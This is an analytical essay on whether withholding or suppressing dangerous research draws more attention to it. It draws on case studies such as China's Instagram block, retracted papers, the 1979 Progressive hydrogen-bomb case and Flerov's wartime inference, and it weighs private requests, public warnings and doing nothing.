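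China's block of Instagram shows that suppression can backfire even when the blocked site loses users. On September 29, 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked the photo-sharing site. In a sample of posts tagged with a location in mainland China, the political scientists Will Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found that the number of people posting each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376. But those who kept using Instagram needed software to get around the government's filters, and one such program rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone apps downloaded in China.

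The same software opened other sites that China had blocked for years. New Twitter accounts from mainland China jumped by more than 600% that day. Twitter use did not jump in Hong Kong, which has no such filters, so the protests alone are an unlikely explanation. Most newcomers wanted to follow celebrities, but by their second day they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users. A scientific paper has no daily users, so this effect matters less for a journal's refusal than for a sudden ban on a website or software tool that many scientists rely on.

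Roberts told Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that visible censorship suggests a government has something to hide. Small obstacles can work better because most people are impatient. China slowed Google down for years before blocking it completely in 2014, and the slowdown may have led users to switch to other services without looking for a way around the filters.

Buntain et al. (2020), in *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms*, found that a quiet restriction worked outside China too. When YouTube stopped recommending certain misleading videos but left them online, people shared fewer of them on other sites. Buntain et al. warn that deleting popular videos might have backfired, but they did not test this.

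The attention that suppression attracts can be strong but brief. In September 2022 Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from attacks, dropped Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) reports that searches for the forum rose sevenfold and visits to its main addresses doubled, but interest declined sharply after a few days. A few days of curiosity may not matter much for a website, but they matter more for a dangerous paper because one reader can save a copy.

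### When a journal withdraws a paper

Retractions provide the closest thing to a large dataset on whether suppressing research makes it better known. Journals usually leave retracted papers online, marked as unreliable, and researchers can count how often people mention them before and after retraction.

Serghiou, Marton and Ioannidis (2021), in *Media and social media attention to retracted articles according to Altmetric*, studied 3,097 retracted papers. Of the 168 that had attracted substantial attention in the news or on social media, 156 received more attention than their retraction notices. But a retraction notice can also revive interest in a paper. Among 279 papers that journals had retracted within the past year, most of that year's new attention came after the retraction.

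One of the papers claimed that branding could persuade schoolchildren to choose healthier food. Serghiou and colleagues found four tweets about it before the retraction and 743 afterward, none of them critical. All but one repeated the same sentence, which suggested that stickers make children choose fruit over cookies. The retraction may not have caused the increase, since a popular account could have repeated the claim without knowing about the retraction. Still, withdrawing a paper doesn't stop people from spreading its main idea.

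Comparisons with other papers suggest that retraction has a modest effect on attention. *Online Engagement with Retracted Articles* (2022) compared retracted papers with similar papers over the same periods. About 31% of tweets about the retracted papers came after the retraction, compared with 27% for the others. Those later tweets received 31% of all likes for the retracted papers and 38% for the others. Automated accounts posted many of the tweets, which partly explains these differences.

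Attention can also help a correction spread. Memon, West and O'Connor (2025), in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, matched 5,256 retracted papers with papers from the same journal and year that had been cited equally often. The most cited retracted papers got the most attention around the time of their retraction, but also lost the most citations afterward. Memon and colleagues suggest that people pass on news of a retraction mainly to others who already know the finding, so few people hear or care about the retraction of an obscure paper.

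This is reassuring about false results but not about dangerous ones. Readers usually take a retraction to mean that a result doesn't work, so an attacker has less reason to use it. Refusing a paper on security grounds implies that the result does work. Nobody seems to have measured whether such papers are read more than similar papers that drew no objections, so we can't quantify the effect for dual-use research.

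### What the hydrogen bomb case revealed

In 1979 the US government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author, Howard Morland, was a former Air Force pilot with no security clearance. He had worked out the design from published sources, interviews and tours of weapons factories, partly to show that official secrecy was keeping citizens out of the debate over nuclear weapons.

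The Department of Energy read a draft and told the magazine that the article contained secret information. Under American law, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the start, even if a private citizen works it out. The department offered to help rewrite the article, but the editors refused. In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, issued an injunction against publication. He did not think the article would let someone build a bomb at home, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country get one sooner.

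The injunction kept the article out of print for about six months, but the case led other people to look for the same information. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a more detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where it had ended up by mistake. Four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained to a senator that the government's statements in the case had revealed sensitive facts, and a student newspaper in Berkeley printed their letter.

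Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, then wrote to another senator with his own account of the design. The *Madison Press Connection* printed his letter on September 16. The government dropped its suit the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

A weapons scientist abroad may have learned more from the lawsuit than from Morland's article, although the article explained more about the bomb to most readers. Morland was an amateur with a theory, and without the lawsuit few outsiders could have told whether he was right. The government confirmed that he was close by going to court and having senior officials swear that the article was dangerous. In December the magazine printed a correction from Morland, who had learned more about the design during the case.

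If officials had refused to confirm or deny anything, readers would have had to judge the article for themselves. But officials who believed the article could spread hydrogen bombs couldn't ask a judge to ban it without saying that it mattered. The secrecy orders of 1978 and the leak of Merkle's paper also brought publicity, on a smaller scale, to work that the government wanted to keep quiet.

No evidence has emerged that the article or the lawsuit helped any country build a hydrogen bomb. To build one, a country would first need an ordinary atomic bomb, as well as rare materials and a large team of experts. The case is good evidence that trying to suppress a secret can confirm it, but not that the confirmation led to misuse.

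### What attackers notice

Direct evidence about what attackers notice is rare. The best-known example comes from a computer that Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, bought in Kabul in 2001. It contained a 1999 memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, about chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that his group had become aware of them only because its enemies kept saying publicly how easy they were to make.

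Al-Zawahiri was describing public warnings, not an attempt to suppress a particular paper. The memo still shows that an attention hazard can be real, but not how much the warnings helped the group, which had many other sources of ideas. It is also one man's explanation, and he may have exaggerated the enemy's role.

The number of new readers may matter less than who they are. Bradshaw describes a diving company that sued an internet forum over claims that its equipment was unsafe. The national press ignored the case, but scuba divers, the company's customers, heard about it. A dispute over a virology paper could likewise go unnoticed by the public while reaching everyone with the skills to use the paper. The bird flu dispute reached both groups, who learned from months of coverage that the valuable part of the research was a short list of mutations.

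### A silence in the journals

Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, worked out that America had a secret without hearing of any attempt to suppress research. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had announced in the *Physical Review* their discovery that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. Flerov expected other physicists to respond.

In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov was serving in the air force in Voronezh, where he looked through foreign journals at the university library. He found no response to the discovery of spontaneous fission that he had made with Konstantin Petrzhak. He also found that American papers on fission had stopped appearing and that the well-known physicists who used to write them were no longer publishing. He concluded that the Americans had made the subject secret because they were working on a bomb. He wrote to the official in charge of wartime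 science, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge that Soviet scientists start work on a bomb too.

Flerov was right about the secrecy, which Breit's committee had organized in 1940. But missing papers alone would have been weak evidence, because many physicists had left their usual research to work on radar and other wartime projects. Flerov knew the field well enough to notice who had stopped publishing, and he already believed that a bomb was possible. Someone who knew less might not have concluded anything from the missing papers.

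It is unclear how much Flerov's warning changed. Soviet spies had been sending reports on the British bomb project since the autumn of 1941, so the government already had better evidence than missing journal articles. It approved a small uranium project in September 1942 and put Igor Kurchatov, Flerov's former supervisor, in charge the following year. It also brought Flerov back from the front to join the project. The letters may have made officials take the spies' reports more seriously, but the project stayed fairly small until the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945.

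Flerov also learned nothing from the silence about how to build a bomb. He could infer that Americans thought the work important, but not Fermi's figure for graphite or the contents of Turner's paper. Withholding those papers could still delay a rival who had guessed why they were withheld. Breit's committee might have hidden even the work's importance for longer if the leading physicists had kept publishing harmless papers on fission. A journal that holds back one paper in an active field leaves a much smaller gap in the literature.

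Leaving a detail out of a paper avoids a long gap in publication, but if the paper says what is missing, readers know what to look for. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic withheld even the dates on which their models had found weaknesses in encryption, apparently with readers like Flerov in mind.

### The cases nobody hears about

The Streisand, *The Progressive* and Flerov cases are famous because somebody found out about the attempted suppression. When suppression succeeds, outsiders rarely hear about it, so a collection of known cases makes backfire look more common than it is. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 2% of 1,000 attempts backfire, and outsiders hear about 90% of those but only about 1% of the rest. They would know of 18 backfires and about 10 other attempts, so backfires would make up about 64% of known cases.

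| | Backfired | Did not backfire | Share that backfired |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Attempts that outsiders hear about | 18 | 10 | 64% |

Anyone who studied only the 28 known cases would conclude that suppression usually backfires, although it does so one time in 50.

Jansen and Martin point out that studies of famous failures of censorship have no control group. They looked for cases in which censorship had at least partly worked. One was Echelon, an electronic spying system run by the United States and four allies. Activists in Britain uncovered parts of it in the 1970s and 1980s, and Nicky Hager published a book about it in 1996. Anyone could find this information, but few people looked for it, and most of the public didn't know about such programs until Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013.

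They also list five ways in which powerful people reduce outrage over censorship: hiding it, discrediting the target, misrepresenting events, using official procedures to make it look fair, and intimidating or rewarding those involved. Several of these would be wrong for someone who honestly wants to prevent harm, and they make the story worse if it comes out. In 2009 the trading company Trafigura obtained a British court order that barred newspapers from even mentioning the order. Twitter users worked out overnight what it concealed, and the company gave up by midday.

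Bradshaw thinks reactions large enough to reach the national news are very rare. He notes that Google receives a vast number of requests to remove material, and almost none cause a scandal. He also cites a study of web pages that Google had removed from some search results. Visits to those pages jumped in only a few cases when someone republished the links. Even *Censorship is Futile* (2014), a study of blocked websites in Pakistan and Turkey, concedes that the Streisand effect is not a cure for censorship.

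Bradshaw presents his conclusion as a best guess, and his argument has limits. Most people who get a takedown request have little reason to fight it. Requests to scientists could backfire more often, because a scientist has spent years on a paper, works in a profession that dislikes secrecy and may know reporters. Smaller reactions, such as a quarrel among specialists, can also lead an attacker to a paper without anyone noticing, since the attacker won't announce it. Counting known cases may therefore overstate how often suppression causes a public scandal and miss some of the most important harm.

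The quiet cases show that withholding research doesn't have to backfire. Garner withheld his barcode method and the army scientists destroyed their virus without any public reaction at the time. In both cases the people who had the result made the decision, so nobody felt censored. Nonlinear's guide includes a comment that the Streisand effect is unlikely if people control information from the start, because nobody then has to suppress it.

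### Ask privately, warn publicly or do nothing

A private request is usually the best choice if few people know about the work and the authors can still withhold the dangerous part, but it can also lead more people to read the work. Suppose a paper would get 1,000 readers if nobody objected. A request has a 40% chance of persuading the authors to withhold it completely, but they might instead complain publicly, and the paper would then get 10,000 readers.

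The request lowers the expected number of readers to 690 if the chance of a public complaint is 1%, but raises it to 1,500 if the chance is 10%. By this measure, the request does more harm than good once the chance exceeds about 4%. The measure is crude because most of the extra readers would be harmless, but it shows why a requester should think about how the authors will react. A friendly call from a colleague is less likely to become news than a lawyer's letter, and it leaves nothing in writing for someone to post.

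The request can also reveal too much to the authors, or to anyone they show it to. A requester can ask to discuss one section of the paper without describing the worst way to use it. Anyone consulting several scientists should tell each one only what they need to know to give an opinion.

Too much secrecy can also do harm, because people can't object to work they never hear about. *Bioinfohazards*, by Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, describes how Janet Mertz, a graduate student in the early 1970s, told other students about a genetic engineering experiment that her laboratory was considering. That informal conversation, which took place before there was a paper to suppress, was enough to lead another scientist, Robert Pollack, to raise the possible dangers with her supervisor, Paul Berg. Berg's laboratory had not fully thought them through.

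A public warning makes sense when many people must act to protect themselves and nobody can reach them all privately. It should focus on what they need to do. A warning also does less additional harm when the work is already in the news, because attackers have probably heard of it.

Criticizing a particular paper in public is riskier. The critic has to identify the paper, explain why it is dangerous and persuade people to care, all of which could also draw an attacker's attention to it. A critic who wants to change how journals handle such work can often describe the problem without naming a recent paper, but readers can't check a vague accusation and editors can more easily ignore it. Citing an old, well-known case, such as the mousepox experiment, avoids most of these difficulties.

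Public criticism can also change what other scientists do. For *The Chilling Effect* (2008), Kempner interviewed 30 researchers and surveyed 82 after critics had publicly attacked their federal grants as a waste of money. None had lost their funding, but about half now removed potentially controversial words from their grant proposals, and a quarter had dropped whole topics. The critics complained about money rather than danger, so biologists might react differently to a security warning. If they also removed such words, keyword searches like ASM's would be more likely to miss dangerous work.

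Doing nothing is often best when a paper is already public, few people have noticed it and no defender needs to act. Objecting could draw attention to it without removing any copies. Before deciding, a worried reader can ask one or two trusted experts whether a defense exists. If one does, the reader can warn the people who would have to install it. Those people may not need to know which paper prompted the warning.
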